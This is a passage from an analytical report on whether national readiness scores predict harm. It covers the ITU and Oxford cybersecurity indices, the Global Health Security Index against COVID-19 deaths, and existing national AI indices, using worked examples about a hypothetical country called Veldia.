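| Share of successful attacks detected | 80% | 40% |
| Share of detected attacks disclosed | 75% | 50% |
| Incidents on record | 60 | 10 |

An attack on Veldia is five times less likely to succeed than one on its neighbour, yet Veldia records six times as many incidents. Dividing by the number of attempts makes Veldia look safer, with 6 recorded incidents per 1,000 attempts to its neighbour's 10. But if the neighbour detected only 20% of successful attacks, its recorded rate would be 5 per 1,000, and it would again look safer than Veldia. A researcher therefore has to correct for how many attacks each country faces and how fully it records the successful ones.

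Rich, digital countries probably resemble Veldia on most of these rows. Vergara Cobos classes 80% of disclosed incidents in high-income countries as financially motivated, compared with 41% in developing countries. Criminals may target countries where there is more money to steal, although she also suspects that private firms in developing countries face weaker duties to disclose. Lange and colleagues found that access controls were associated with more reported incidents among European firms, which fits the same pattern.

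The way an index is scored can even cause higher scores to go with more reported incidents. The ITU gives countries credit for breach-notification rules, among other regulations. If a country passes such a rule, its score and its count of disclosed breaches both rise, even if attackers succeed as often as before.

The foreword to the World Bank book states that over 40% of incidents go unreported, without explaining where the figure comes from. If every country left 40% unreported, comparisons would suffer little, because each country's count would be 60% of the true number. Comparisons become misleading when the rates differ between countries. If two countries each suffer 100 incidents, and one leaves 20% unreported while the other leaves 60%, the average is still 40%, but the first appears to have twice as many incidents as the second.

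Incident counts also depend on the database. *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024) uses one database from the University of Maryland, which relied mostly on English-language websites, and another built for the study from news headlines in 98 languages. Since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, incidents had grown by about 24% a year in the Maryland data and about 4% a year in the multilingual data. The Maryland database had no incidents for about two thirds of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which may reflect its reliance on English-language websites.

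### Counting infected computers

Microsoft's data avoid much of this, because software detected the infections and nobody had to report them. The company's Malicious Software Removal Tool runs every month on more than a billion Windows computers. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues took records from over 100 million of them for June to September 2014 and kept the roughly 10% that had no antivirus product enabled. They calculated the share of these computers in each country that had at least one infection during the four months, then compared these infection rates with the first edition of ITU's index, also from 2014.

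Across 154 countries, the raw correlation between index score and infection rate was −0.38, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer infections. The researchers then added eight other factors: total GDP, years of schooling, international bandwidth, four measures of broadband speed, and the share of computers with up-to-date antivirus protection. The index's coefficient became 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07. A score one standard deviation higher went with an infection rate 0.02 standard deviations higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for antivirus protection was −0.65.

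This result counts against the index as a predictor, because the score added no information about infections beyond a country's antivirus use, years of schooling and connection quality. The result is weaker evidence that national policy doesn't work. If a government's awareness campaign persuades people to install antivirus software, a regression that holds antivirus use constant hides the campaign's benefit. The researchers suggest that the index may act through such intermediate factors.

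The sample also changed. The regression dropped every country with a missing figure, which reduced it to 50 countries, and no more than two developing countries had data on fast broadband. So the zero result is almost entirely about richer countries. When the researchers split the countries by level of human development, and left the broadband shares out for the poorest group, they got three different answers:

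| Group | Countries | Coefficient of the index | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 25 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Newly industrialised | 22 | +0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Developing | 22 | −0.51 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The results for developed and developing countries support the index. Among developed countries, a score one standard deviation higher went with an infection rate about 1.3 percentage points lower, a modest but useful difference given that infection rates had a standard deviation of about 6 points. However, the regressions for the first two groups fit nine factors to 25 countries or fewer, so a few unusual countries could change the result. It's also hard to see why national commitments would reduce infections in the richest and poorest countries but not in those in between. Chance plausibly explains part of the pattern.

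Even a convincing result would have had limited meaning. The score and the infections date from the same year, so the study didn't test whether the score predicts future incidents. The removal tool looked only for some common types of malicious software on personal computers, so its results are weak evidence about targeted attacks on a ministry. Automatic counting can also miss infections. The tool found infections on only 2% of unprotected Chinese computers, while the regression predicted 23%. The researchers left China out, partly because Microsoft's own research suggested that the low figure might not reflect the real threat there.

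### What the Oxford maturity ratings predict

Researchers linked to Oxford's GCSCC have tested twice whether national cybersecurity capacity helps ordinary users. In *Cyber Security Capacity*, Dutton, Creese and colleagues analysed about 120 countries and concluded that capacity had "a strong impact in lowering end-user security problems". The centre hadn't yet reviewed enough countries to use its own maturity ratings, so the researchers built substitute measures from World Economic Forum, World Bank and other data. The result therefore supports the idea that capacity matters, but it doesn't validate any published readiness score. The researchers measured end-user problems by rates of unlicensed software and by the malware encounters Microsoft recorded, rather than by surveying users.

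*Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, by Creese, Dutton and colleagues, used maturity ratings for 73 countries. The centre had reviewed 42 of them, and the Organization of American States had surveyed the other 31 with a questionnaire based on the same model. For its regressions, the study averaged each country's ratings into an overall score from 1 to 5, which the maturity model itself does not provide. Nearly 80% of the countries scored below 2, so the study mostly compares countries at early stages of cybersecurity development.

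The most relevant outcome was the share of computers running Microsoft's security products that encountered malware, which averaged about 23%. Across the 41 countries with data, a country one full stage higher had an encounter rate 5.04 percentage points lower, holding wealth, the number of internet users and the share of people online constant. The standard error was 4.84, which gives a 95% interval from about 14.5 points lower to 4.4 points higher. These data are compatible with a very large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. With so few countries, the study could reliably detect only a strong correlation, roughly 0.44 or more after allowing for the controls.

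Timing is a further problem. The centre carried out its reviews between 2015 and 2020, but the malware data stop in early 2017, so for some countries the supposed effect of capacity came before anyone had measured the capacity.

The result for unlicensed software was clearer. Across 40 countries, each additional stage of maturity was associated with a rate of unlicensed software 18.02 points lower, with a standard error of 6.54. Unlicensed copies often miss security updates, so a lower rate is probably good for security, but unlicensed software is a risk factor rather than a harm. Governments that enforce cybercrime laws may also enforce copyright, which would produce the same correlation even if cybersecurity policy had no effect on piracy.

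Creese and colleagues also linked maturity to greater internet use by individuals, firms and governments, and to stronger freedom of expression. They conclude that capacity building matters and treat the malware result as encouraging. That seems too favorable a reading of the evidence on incidents. A government that does much of its business online has good reason to invest in security, so some of the links with internet use may arise because use increases capacity.

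### Growth, losses and one law

The World Bank paper by Vergara Cobos and colleagues covers more than 10,000 disclosed incidents in 190 countries, and its data include ITU's index. It relates incidents to national income and the index to the growth of industries, but it does not regress incidents on the index, so it does not test whether the index predicts them.

In developing countries, 1% more disclosed incidents was associated with about 0.014% lower GDP per person, so twice as many incidents would correspond to GDP per person about 1% lower. The estimate for high-income countries was indistinguishable from zero, as were all the estimates from the multilingual database. Even if incidents do make countries poorer, these estimates don't show whether high-scoring countries have fewer incidents.

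The test involving the index has one real strength, which is that the scores predate the growth they are compared with. Using ITU's 2014 scores for 183 countries, the paper finds that the industries attackers favour grew faster between 2014 and 2021, relative to other industries, in countries with high scores. It presents this as evidence that countries benefit from cybersecurity commitments.

The test relies on a problematic measure of attackers' preferences, the number of disclosed incidents in each industry in the United States. There were 4 in agriculture, 11 in construction and between 79 and 237 in each of the other four industries, so the test largely compares farming and building with the rest of the economy. High-scoring countries tend to be richer, and their economies may have been moving away from farming for reasons unrelated to hackers. The biggest gap in growth between low-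 and high-scoring countries was in agriculture, the industry with the fewest disclosed incidents.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with an instrument, a variable that should be related to the scores but have no other connection to growth. This gave an estimate about five times as large. But they built the instrument by marking the 56 countries in which heavily attacked industries had grown more slowly. The larger estimate deserves little weight because the instrument was based on the outcome it was supposed to help explain.

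*Banking system stability* (2025) studies a narrower question with a better design. It compares each country's record before and after the country passed a cybercrime law, allowing for worldwide changes from year to year. This removes the effect of steady differences between countries, such as a long-standing habit of secrecy. After a law passed, recorded incidents were about 12% lower (p = 0.059), and losses were also lower (p = 0.045). If anything, a new law would probably encourage victims to report incidents, so the fall in recorded incidents is more impressive.

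The size of the effect on losses is much less certain than its sign. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the loss in dollars, so going from no loss to a million-dollar loss raises it by 13.8. A law could therefore produce the reported fall of 0.241 just by preventing one million-dollar loss about every 57 years. Governments may also hire investigators or train judges around the time they pass a law, and the law's estimated effect would then include the effect of those measures.

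This is probably the best evidence that readiness indices include at least one indicator worth counting. But it validates only that indicator, and a total score that combines it with eighty others could still have no predictive value.

Other researchers take the index's validity for granted. *Innovation and cybersecurity resilience in Central and Eastern Europe* (2025) uses ITU's index to measure cybersecurity performance in 11 countries. This can show whether innovative countries score well, but it can't test whether the index is valid. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether the full ITU or Estonian score predicts countries' later incidents after adjusting for exposure and reporting.

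### Setting commitments against exposure

Vergara Cobos built an exposure score from 23 measures of countries' digital development, economies, politics and cybersecurity, and plotted it against ITU's 2024 scores for cybersecurity commitments. Most high-income countries scored high on both, and most low-income countries scored low on both. Some middle-income countries had above-median exposure but below-median commitments, and she suggests they may face the highest relative risk. Brazil and Mexico were above the median on both, and they are the two most targeted countries in Latin America.

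This is a sensible way to decide where to send help, and it explains why a good score may not be enough for Brazil. But it can't be used to test whether scores predict incidents, because the exposure score includes the number of incidents a country has already disclosed. Vergara Cobos also set the weights partly by how strongly each measure correlates with incidents. She notes that the resulting exposure ranking is consistent with the distribution of disclosed incidents, but the way the score is built almost guarantees this.

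Her other comparison looks at countries' initial commitments and then at how incidents changed afterward. Between 2014 and 2023, yearly disclosed incidents grew to about 3.1 times their starting level in countries that began with low commitments, and to about twice their starting level in countries that began with high ones. This mildly supports the index. However, countries with low commitments often start with very few recorded incidents, so a few more newspaper reports can triple the count. Internet use also grew faster in developing countries, which gave attackers more new targets there.

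The growth rates by income group don't fit the encouraging reading very well either. Disclosed incidents grew by 17% a year in lower-middle-income countries (median 2024 score 63), 37% in upper-middle-income countries (66) and 22% in high-income countries (94). If commitments were the main influence on incident growth, the group with the lowest median score shouldn't have had the slowest growth.

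Sorted by outcome, the tests support different verdicts on whether a national score predicts harm:

| Outcome | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware infections | Against overall, weakly for in two groups | No link in 50 countries after controls, and inconsistent signs when split by development |
| Malware encounters | Undecided | Too few countries, and some scores came after the outcome |
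| Unlicensed software | For | A risk factor, however, and not itself a harm |
| Disclosed incidents | Weakly for | Slower growth where commitments began high, but no controls |
| Direct financial losses | Untested for any total score | One study of cybercrime laws found lower losses |
| Industry growth | Weakly for | The test largely compares farming and building with other industries |
| State-backed intrusions | Untested | No test separated them from other attacks |

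### Costa Rica, Albania and the United States

On 17 April 2022, criminals began a ransomware attack on Costa Rica that reached about 26 government agencies, including the finance ministry and the social security fund. It lasted 56 days, and the government declared a national emergency, the first by any country over a cyberattack. Vergara Cobos cites an estimated cost of 2.4% of a year's GDP. That estimate is rough because it applies a loss of about $30 million a day to the whole period.

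The 2020 edition of the ITU's index, the latest at the time, gave Costa Rica about 67 out of 100 and Albania about 64, both well above the world average of 51.7. Later in 2022, an attack on Albania destroyed government data and disabled most of its online public services, including tax payments and civil registries. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. Albania hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, which gave it a powerful enemy, and counting laws and agencies doesn't measure that risk.

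Ukraine scored about 66, between the other two. It faced a wave of Russian attacks that year and kept most of its government's online services running. Three countries with nearly identical scores therefore had quite different years. Ukraine had faced serious attacks since at least 2015, when malware cut power to about 225,000 customers, and its engineers may have learned things from them that a questionnaire could not measure.

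The United States scored much higher. In December 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had spent months inside the networks of several federal agencies after tampering with SolarWinds software. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline for six days and set off panic buying. The latest edition of ITU's index at the time of both incidents ranked the United States second in the world. A few weeks after the pipeline reopened, ITU published its 2020 edition, which gave the country 100 out of 100.

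The United States had many of the commitments that ITU counts, but the pipeline attackers got in through an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity. A national index would probably miss one company's forgotten account. The United States is also the most exposed country in Vergara Cobos's ranking and has about 48% of the world's disclosed incidents in her data, so we should expect some spectacular failures there.

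These cases show that a perfect score doesn't guarantee safety, but high scorers could still suffer incidents less often. Suppose each of the 46 countries in ITU's top tier has a 5% chance of a national-scale incident each year, while every other country has a 15% chance. The score would then be a very useful predictor, but there would still be a 91% chance each year of at least one such incident in the top tier, and the press would report it.

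Case studies are better at showing why defences failed. An investigator can check whether Costa Rica lost 56 days because it lacked something the index counts, such as an incident team, or something it doesn't, such as usable backups. If countries usually lacked things the index doesn't count, its builder has a good reason to change the questions.

Albania rose to the top of the Estonian index only after it had suffered a disastrous incident. A researcher who compared 2026 scores with incidents since 2014 would still count it as a top scorer that suffered one. With enough countries like this, high scores could appear to cause attacks.

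### A study that could settle the matter

The basic design is to take each country's score at one date and count the harm over the following years. Scores from ITU's 2020 edition, for example, could go with incidents from 2022 to 2024. To keep editions comparable, the researchers would build the scores only from questions that appear in all of them. A simple version of the model would be:

log(expected incidents) = a + log(exposure) + b × score + c × log(income) + d × reporting law

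Moving the logarithm of exposure to the left-hand side shows that the model describes incidents per unit of exposure. The coefficient b measures how this rate changes with a country's score. If b is −0.01, a country that scores ten points higher should suffer about 10% fewer incidents than an equally exposed country with the same income and reporting rules.

Exposure is the hardest part to measure. Attempted attacks would be the ideal measure, but nobody counts them consistently worldwide. The researchers could instead combine the number of connected devices, the size of the financial sector and involvement in international conflicts, all measured before the incidents. They should enter past incidents separately. They should also control for political stability, since in a regression on 85 countries Vergara Cobos found about 81% fewer disclosed incidents in stable countries than in unstable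 ones, other things being equal. The main model should leave out antivirus use, because good policy may reduce incidents by increasing it. A second model could include it to see how much of the effect disappears.

Data on incidents have improved. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* contained 16,382 events in 175 countries as of February 2026, classified by type of attacker, motive, sector and observable effects. Researchers could use it to test separately whether scores predict criminal and state-backed attacks. The results may well differ, because a state set on breaching a particular ministry won't move on to an easier country. But the database added multilingual news monitoring only in 2025. That change alone may make that year's counts jump for countries whose press doesn't publish in English, so a study that spans 2025 would need to use the same sources throughout.

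To account for differences in reporting, the researchers could record when each country began requiring disclosure and how widely the requirement applies. They could also repeat the analysis using only events that are almost impossible to hide, such as a tax office or hospital network that stops serving the public for more than a day. If the score predicts those events as well as it predicts disclosed breaches, differences in disclosure probably don't explain the result. The duration of these events matters too, because readiness includes recovery, and a count of incidents is the same whether a country restores its systems in six days or 56.

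A single comparison of countries may miss a weak correlation between score and harm. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the usual 80% probability takes nearly 200 countries, and the ITU scores 194. Researchers would therefore need to combine several editions of the index and account for the fact that repeated scores for the same country are not independent.

Finally, researchers should test whether the score improves forecasts. They could fit one model with the score and one without it to incidents up to 2021, then see which better predicts incidents over the next three years. An insurer already knows a country's income, exposure and past incidents. If adding the score doesn't improve a forecast based on those, the insurer has no reason to use it to set premiums.

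## What COVID-19 showed about a preparedness score

Epidemiologists have run something close to that test on a different index. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The first COVID-19 cases were reported about two months later.

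Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered 140 questions about each country, mostly from public documents, and sorted the answers into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The last covers conditions that affect a country's vulnerability, such as political stability, inequality and infrastructure. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that every country had gaps. *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The United States ranked first in four of the six categories and did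 worst in risk environment, where it came 19th.

### Why high scorers seemed to do worse

By June 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom were among the worst-hit countries. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) compared the ranking with that month's case counts and found that Vietnam and New Zealand had done much better than their ranks suggested. Jamaica and Fiji, which the index ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus.

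Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on two assessments with their reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Global Health Security Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's (WHO) review of countries' health security, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. The two assessments correlated with each other at 0.82, nearly as strongly as the ITU and Estonian cybersecurity indices do, but neither predicted deaths in the expected direction. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similar conclusion for OECD members. NTI replied in *Risky Business* that the United States' top score of 83.5 had never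 meant that the country was fully prepared. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why countries with higher scores would do worse.

Part of the explanation is that some countries count deaths better than others. A country with plenty of tests and good death records reports more of its COVID-19 deaths, just as a country with good security staff reports more break-ins. A study of bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures showed. High-scoring countries also have more old people, who accounted for most COVID-19 deaths.

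Whether the index appeared to predict death rates also depended on when they were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed reported death rates in 20 European countries, which differ less in age and record-keeping than countries worldwide. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of +0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates. The virus probably reached the richer, better-connected countries first.

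### The Lancet study

In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a much more careful test in the *Lancet*. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues) covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, which had already corrected the death counts for under-reporting.

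The researchers split the harm into infections per person and deaths per infection (the infection-fatality ratio). They adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, national income and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the fatality ratio for age, income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other factors. Then they checked whether the remaining differences between countries correlated with preparedness.

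Neither the GHS Index and its components nor the Joint External Evaluation and its components were meaningfully associated with infections or the fatality ratio. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low but did well on both outcomes. Age alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in fatality ratios, and the model left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

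Trust did predict infections. If the link is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections. Doing the same for people's trust in each other would have prevented about 40%, with an uncertainty interval from 24% to 51%. But causation is a big assumption, because countries where people distrust each other also tend to be unequal and corrupt, and a comparison of countries at one time can't easily separate the effects of the three.

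### Counting deaths again

The main reply came from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, the number of people who died from any cause beyond the number expected without a pandemic. A doctor who writes "pneumonia" on a COVID-19 patient's death certificate doesn't affect that figure. For each country they then calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

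ratio = excess deaths / (u₁ × p₁ + u₂ × p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the numbers of people in each age group, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the US COVID-19 death rates for those groups. The denominator is the number of COVID-19 deaths the country would have had if its people had died at the US rate for their age. A ratio below 1 means the country had fewer deaths than that.

Suppose the American death rates were 1 per 1,000 people under 65 and 11 per 1,000 people over 65. Veldia and a poorer neighbour each have nine million people, but a fifth of Veldians are over 65, compared with a twentieth of the neighbour's population.

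| | Veldia | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| Reported deaths per 1,000 people | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Excess deaths | 21,600 | 20,250 |
| Excess deaths per 1,000 people | 2.4 | 2.25 |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 27,000 | 13,500 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Veldia looks four times worse than its neighbour on reported deaths, but about equal on excess deaths. Adjusted for age, Veldia's mortality is roughly half its neighbour's.

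The real data followed much the same pattern. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per person was +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. With the age-adjusted ratio, it was −0.39. After adjusting for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average was 1.79. The p-value of 0.0015 was above the 0.0009 cut-off the researchers set because they ran 57 tests, though the confidence interval they report excludes zero. Replacing the American death rates with those of other countries barely changed the ratios, but all the alternatives were in Europe, North America or northeast Asia.

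A follow-up by Ledesma and colleagues (2024), *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compares results before and after each correction, using deaths 300 days after each country's first reported case. For each 10% increase in the index, reported death rates were 3% higher. They were 7% lower after a correction for missing deaths, and 10% lower after a further correction for age. The first two estimates could easily be zero, and the 95% interval for the third just reaches zero.

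The *Lancet* study had made both of these corrections, but the two studies differ in other ways. Deaths per person are infections per person multiplied by deaths per infection. If preparedness cut each of those by 15%, deaths per person would fall by about 28%, and the combined effect might be detectable in a noisy dataset even if the separate effects were not.

Bollyky and colleagues also removed the effect of income from their outcomes before adding the index. Rich countries tend to score higher, so this step attributes some of the effect of preparedness to income. If the correlation between the index and income were 0.6, the estimated benefit of preparedness would shrink by 36%. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by putting income and the index into the same regression.

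### Deaths that nobody counted

The favourable result depends on IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. Only the risk environment category still predicted lower mortality.

All three sets of estimates rely on statistical models for most of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, where governments don't register every death. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times WHO's. The researchers suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on official COVID-19 counts, which are far too low in those countries. That is plausible, but IHME also filled the gaps with predictions from other facts about each country. If those facts track national development, as the index does, part of the correlation could come from the model. Three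 of the paper's eight authors worked at NTI, so independent confirmation would be especially useful.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 59 countries with an index score and complete monthly death records, to avoid relying on modelled deaths. It divides excess deaths by the deaths expected in a normal year, which partly adjusts for age because countries with older populations expect more deaths. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were examined separately.

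Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries. Their evidence supports this but isn't decisive. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 30 countries, and a correlation would need to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit of preparedness.

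### Which parts of the index predicted deaths

The detailed results from Ledesma and colleagues point the same way. These are correlations with the age-adjusted mortality ratio, before any allowance for income, so a more negative number means a better predictor of low mortality:

| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk environment | −0.59 |
| Government effectiveness, one item within risk environment | −0.60 |
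| Rapid response | −0.34 |
| Prevention | −0.32 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| Detection and reporting | −0.25 |
| International norms | −0.21 |
| Exercising response plans, one item within rapid response | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation, one item within rapid response | −0.03 |

A single measure of government effectiveness did better than the overall index score, which correlated at −0.39. This is a problem for a readiness score, because government effectiveness isn't specific to epidemics and is already available elsewhere. Jang and colleagues came closer to testing whether specific preparations add anything, by entering all six index categories into one regression for 2021. Early detection and risk environment predicted lower mortality, and the other four contributed little.

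The indicator for exercises mainly records whether a country has held and reviewed them, and provides little information about how well anyone performed. Its weak result is therefore less surprising, even if one expects exercises to reveal real ability.

The United States had the highest total score in the world in the 2021 edition, but among 57 high-income countries it had only the 30th best risk environment and the 41st lowest mortality ratio. Its strength in laboratories and planning had offset its weaker risk environment in the total. A profile of separate category scores would have made that weakness easier to see in 2019, although nobody knew then which category would turn out to matter most.

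### What the index's makers changed

For the second edition of the GHS Index, in December 2021, the team added 31 questions on topics such as laboratory strength, supply chains, national plans and government effectiveness, for a total of 171. They also recalculated the 2019 scores with the new questions so that readers could compare the two years. Most cybersecurity indices do not do this when their questionnaires change.

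The recalculated scores can't fairly test the index's predictions, because its makers chose the new questions after seeing how countries had fared, and only the original 2019 scores are a forecast. Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition for their main analysis and report nearly identical results with 2019 scores.

NTI and its partners have been less consistent about what the index is for. In explaining the GHS Index's evolution, they acknowledge that it can't predict how well countries will use their capacities in a crisis. Yet when the 2023 study came out, they announced on the GHS Index website that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacities had lower mortality than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 doesn't support that claim. If scores and mortality followed a roughly bell-shaped pattern, about 63% of countries in the top half for preparedness would be in the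 half with lower mortality, compared with 50% by chance.

The total score is still in use despite all this. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) introduced a separate index for Africa in July 2026. According to GHS Index's *Preparedness in Africa*, the average score was 41.5 out of 100, up from 32.4 in 2021, and 18 countries had stopped providing public evidence of their financing commitments. Some of the change in scores therefore still reflects what governments publish.

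### What a fair test needs

The pandemic was the same in all these studies, and the index nearly so. Researchers found that high scorers did worse, no differently or better depending on which deaths they counted, when they stopped counting and what they adjusted for. A fair test of any readiness score should therefore fix the outcome, the end date and the adjustments before anyone sees the results. It also needs some conditions that COVID-19 happened to provide:

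| Condition | COVID-19 | Cyberattacks | Harm involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every country faces the same hazard at about the same time | Mostly | Rarely | Possible where countries use the same AI models |
| Researchers can estimate harm without official incident reports | Yes, where governments register deaths | Partly, for harms such as infected computers | Not yet |
| The main difference in vulnerability is known and measurable | Yes, age | No, exposure has no agreed measure | No |
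| Scores exist before the harm | Yes | Yes | Only since 2025 |

Even COVID-19 met the first condition imperfectly, because islands could close their borders and keep the virus out. PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. Cyberattacks are further from the ideal, since attackers pick their targets and many victims never report the attacks. The closest equivalent to a pandemic is a malicious program that spreads by itself, such as WannaCry, which reached computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Researchers could compare scores published before such an event with how quickly each country's computers received the fix, which can often be checked by scanning the internet.

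The nearest AI equivalent to the pandemic would be a flaw in a model used worldwide. Every country using the model would be vulnerable on the same day, though not to the same degree. AI has no measure of damage comparable to excess deaths. The company that built the model would repair it, so a national score could predict only what each country did in the meantime, such as how soon Veldia's tax office noticed the problem and switched off its assistant.

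## What the existing AI indices measure

A researcher could run such a test with several existing sets of national AI scores, but most were designed to measure something other than security. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) covers nine indices, none of which has "security" or "safety" in its name.

This section compares five AI indices that give countries a total score. Oxford Insights scores how well governments can put AI to use, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores how well economies could adapt to it. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025) scores how countries govern AI. Largely the same Beijing team built the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The Global Index on Responsible AI is about human rights, and the Global Center on AI Governance announced its second edition in *Artificial intelligence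 (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

| Index | Purpose | Evidence | What goes into the total | Security or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025, 195 countries | How far a government can harness AI for the public | Policies, regulation and economic data | 69 indicators in six pillars, apparently with unequal weights | Part of the resilience pillar |
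| IMF AI Preparedness Index, 174 countries | Whether an economy can adopt AI and adapt to it | Existing statistics | Four areas with equal weights: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, regulation | No area of its own |
| AGILE Index 2025, 40 countries | Whether AI governance keeps up with AI development | Public documents, surveys, databases | 43 indicators in four pillars with equal weights | Reported AI incidents lower the score |
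| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition, 135 countries | Whether countries protect human rights as AI spreads | Research by a network of regional experts | Five dimensions | "Trust and safety" is one dimension |
| Global Index for AI Safety, 40 countries | How prepared countries are for AI safety problems | Public documents, databases, company grades | 12 dimensions in six pillars | ITU's cybersecurity score, and reported AI incidents |

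The two Beijing indices come closest to measuring an outcome, with a count of reported incidents. None of the five indices records how quickly a country detects an attack on its AI systems or recovers from one.

### Adoption, governance and rights

Iida and colleagues call the Oxford index a "signal in the noise" for policymakers. They acknowledge that it is normative because it reflects what they think governments should attend to, but they try not to prescribe how governments should do it. A government that prefers voluntary codes to an AI law can still score well. This partly answers the complaint that one standard can't suit every country, although the total score is still calculated with the same weights for all of them.

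The weights matter for anyone interested in security. The 2024 edition used simple averages throughout, according to *Data Critique*, a University of California project about the data. The 2025 rankings don't fit a simple average of the six pillars. Denmark's pillar scores average 80.0, which would put it fifth, but it ranks 11th, one place below Norway, whose scores average 78.3. Norway leads Denmark on only two pillars, AI infrastructure (by 6.2 points) and development and diffusion (by 1.7). Denmark leads by 12.5 points on resilience, where it has the highest score in the world. If the total is a weighted average, resilience must weigh less than at least one of the two pillars on which Norway leads.

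The overall rank is a poor guide to a country's score on resilience, the pillar most related to security. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall with a resilience score of 43.2, while Kenya ranks 68th with 70.7. The resilience pillar also covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, so even it isn't a security score.

The IMF's index is less closely related to AI security. NIPFP, a research institute under India's finance ministry, describes it as covering preconditions for the spread of AI, such as broadband access, technical skills, adaptable regulation and labour mobility. Veldia could do well on all of these without having anyone who knows how to investigate an attack on the tax assistant. That is reasonable for an index about economic adjustment, but it is a reason not to cite the score as evidence of security.

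The AGILE Index rests on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Its total score can't show whether they match, because strong AI development can offset weak laws and policies in an average. Zeng and colleagues separately sort countries into four types, which are more useful than the ranking for seeing a mismatch. One type, "governance shortfallers", includes Ireland and Israel, which have strong AI development and comparatively weak policy.

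The indicators for governance effectiveness, one of the four AGILE pillars, include school mathematics results, Google searches about AI, survey answers on whether people trust AI, the share of women among AI researchers, and the number of papers on AI governance. None of these measures whether a rule prevented harm. Middle-income countries averaged 46 on this pillar and high-income countries 43, a difference Zeng and colleagues attribute to greater public acceptance of AI in middle-income countries. Greater trust in AI would raise a country's score even if people trusted AI more than they should.

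The Responsible AI index deals most directly with the gap between rules and practice. Using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance reports that more countries are adopting strategies and laws, but that many lack the enforcement tools, institutional capacity and transparency to protect people. However, the index is about rights, and an AI system that respects them can still be easy to hack.

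Many of these builders learned their method from the OECD's handbook, and in February 2026 the OECD (2026) published its own composite, the OECD.AI Index. It has 28 indicators, covers member countries and follows the five policy areas in the organisation's recommendation on AI, from research funding to international cooperation. According to the OECD's *AI Index* page, policymakers wanted an authoritative index, and the OECD meant to offer simple headline figures with more detail underneath. It also promised a "government-endorsed methodology". Endorsement should make governments more willing to accept the results, but it also gives the countries being scored a say in the scoring, as ITU's panel of officials does.

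### Inside the Global Index for AI Safety

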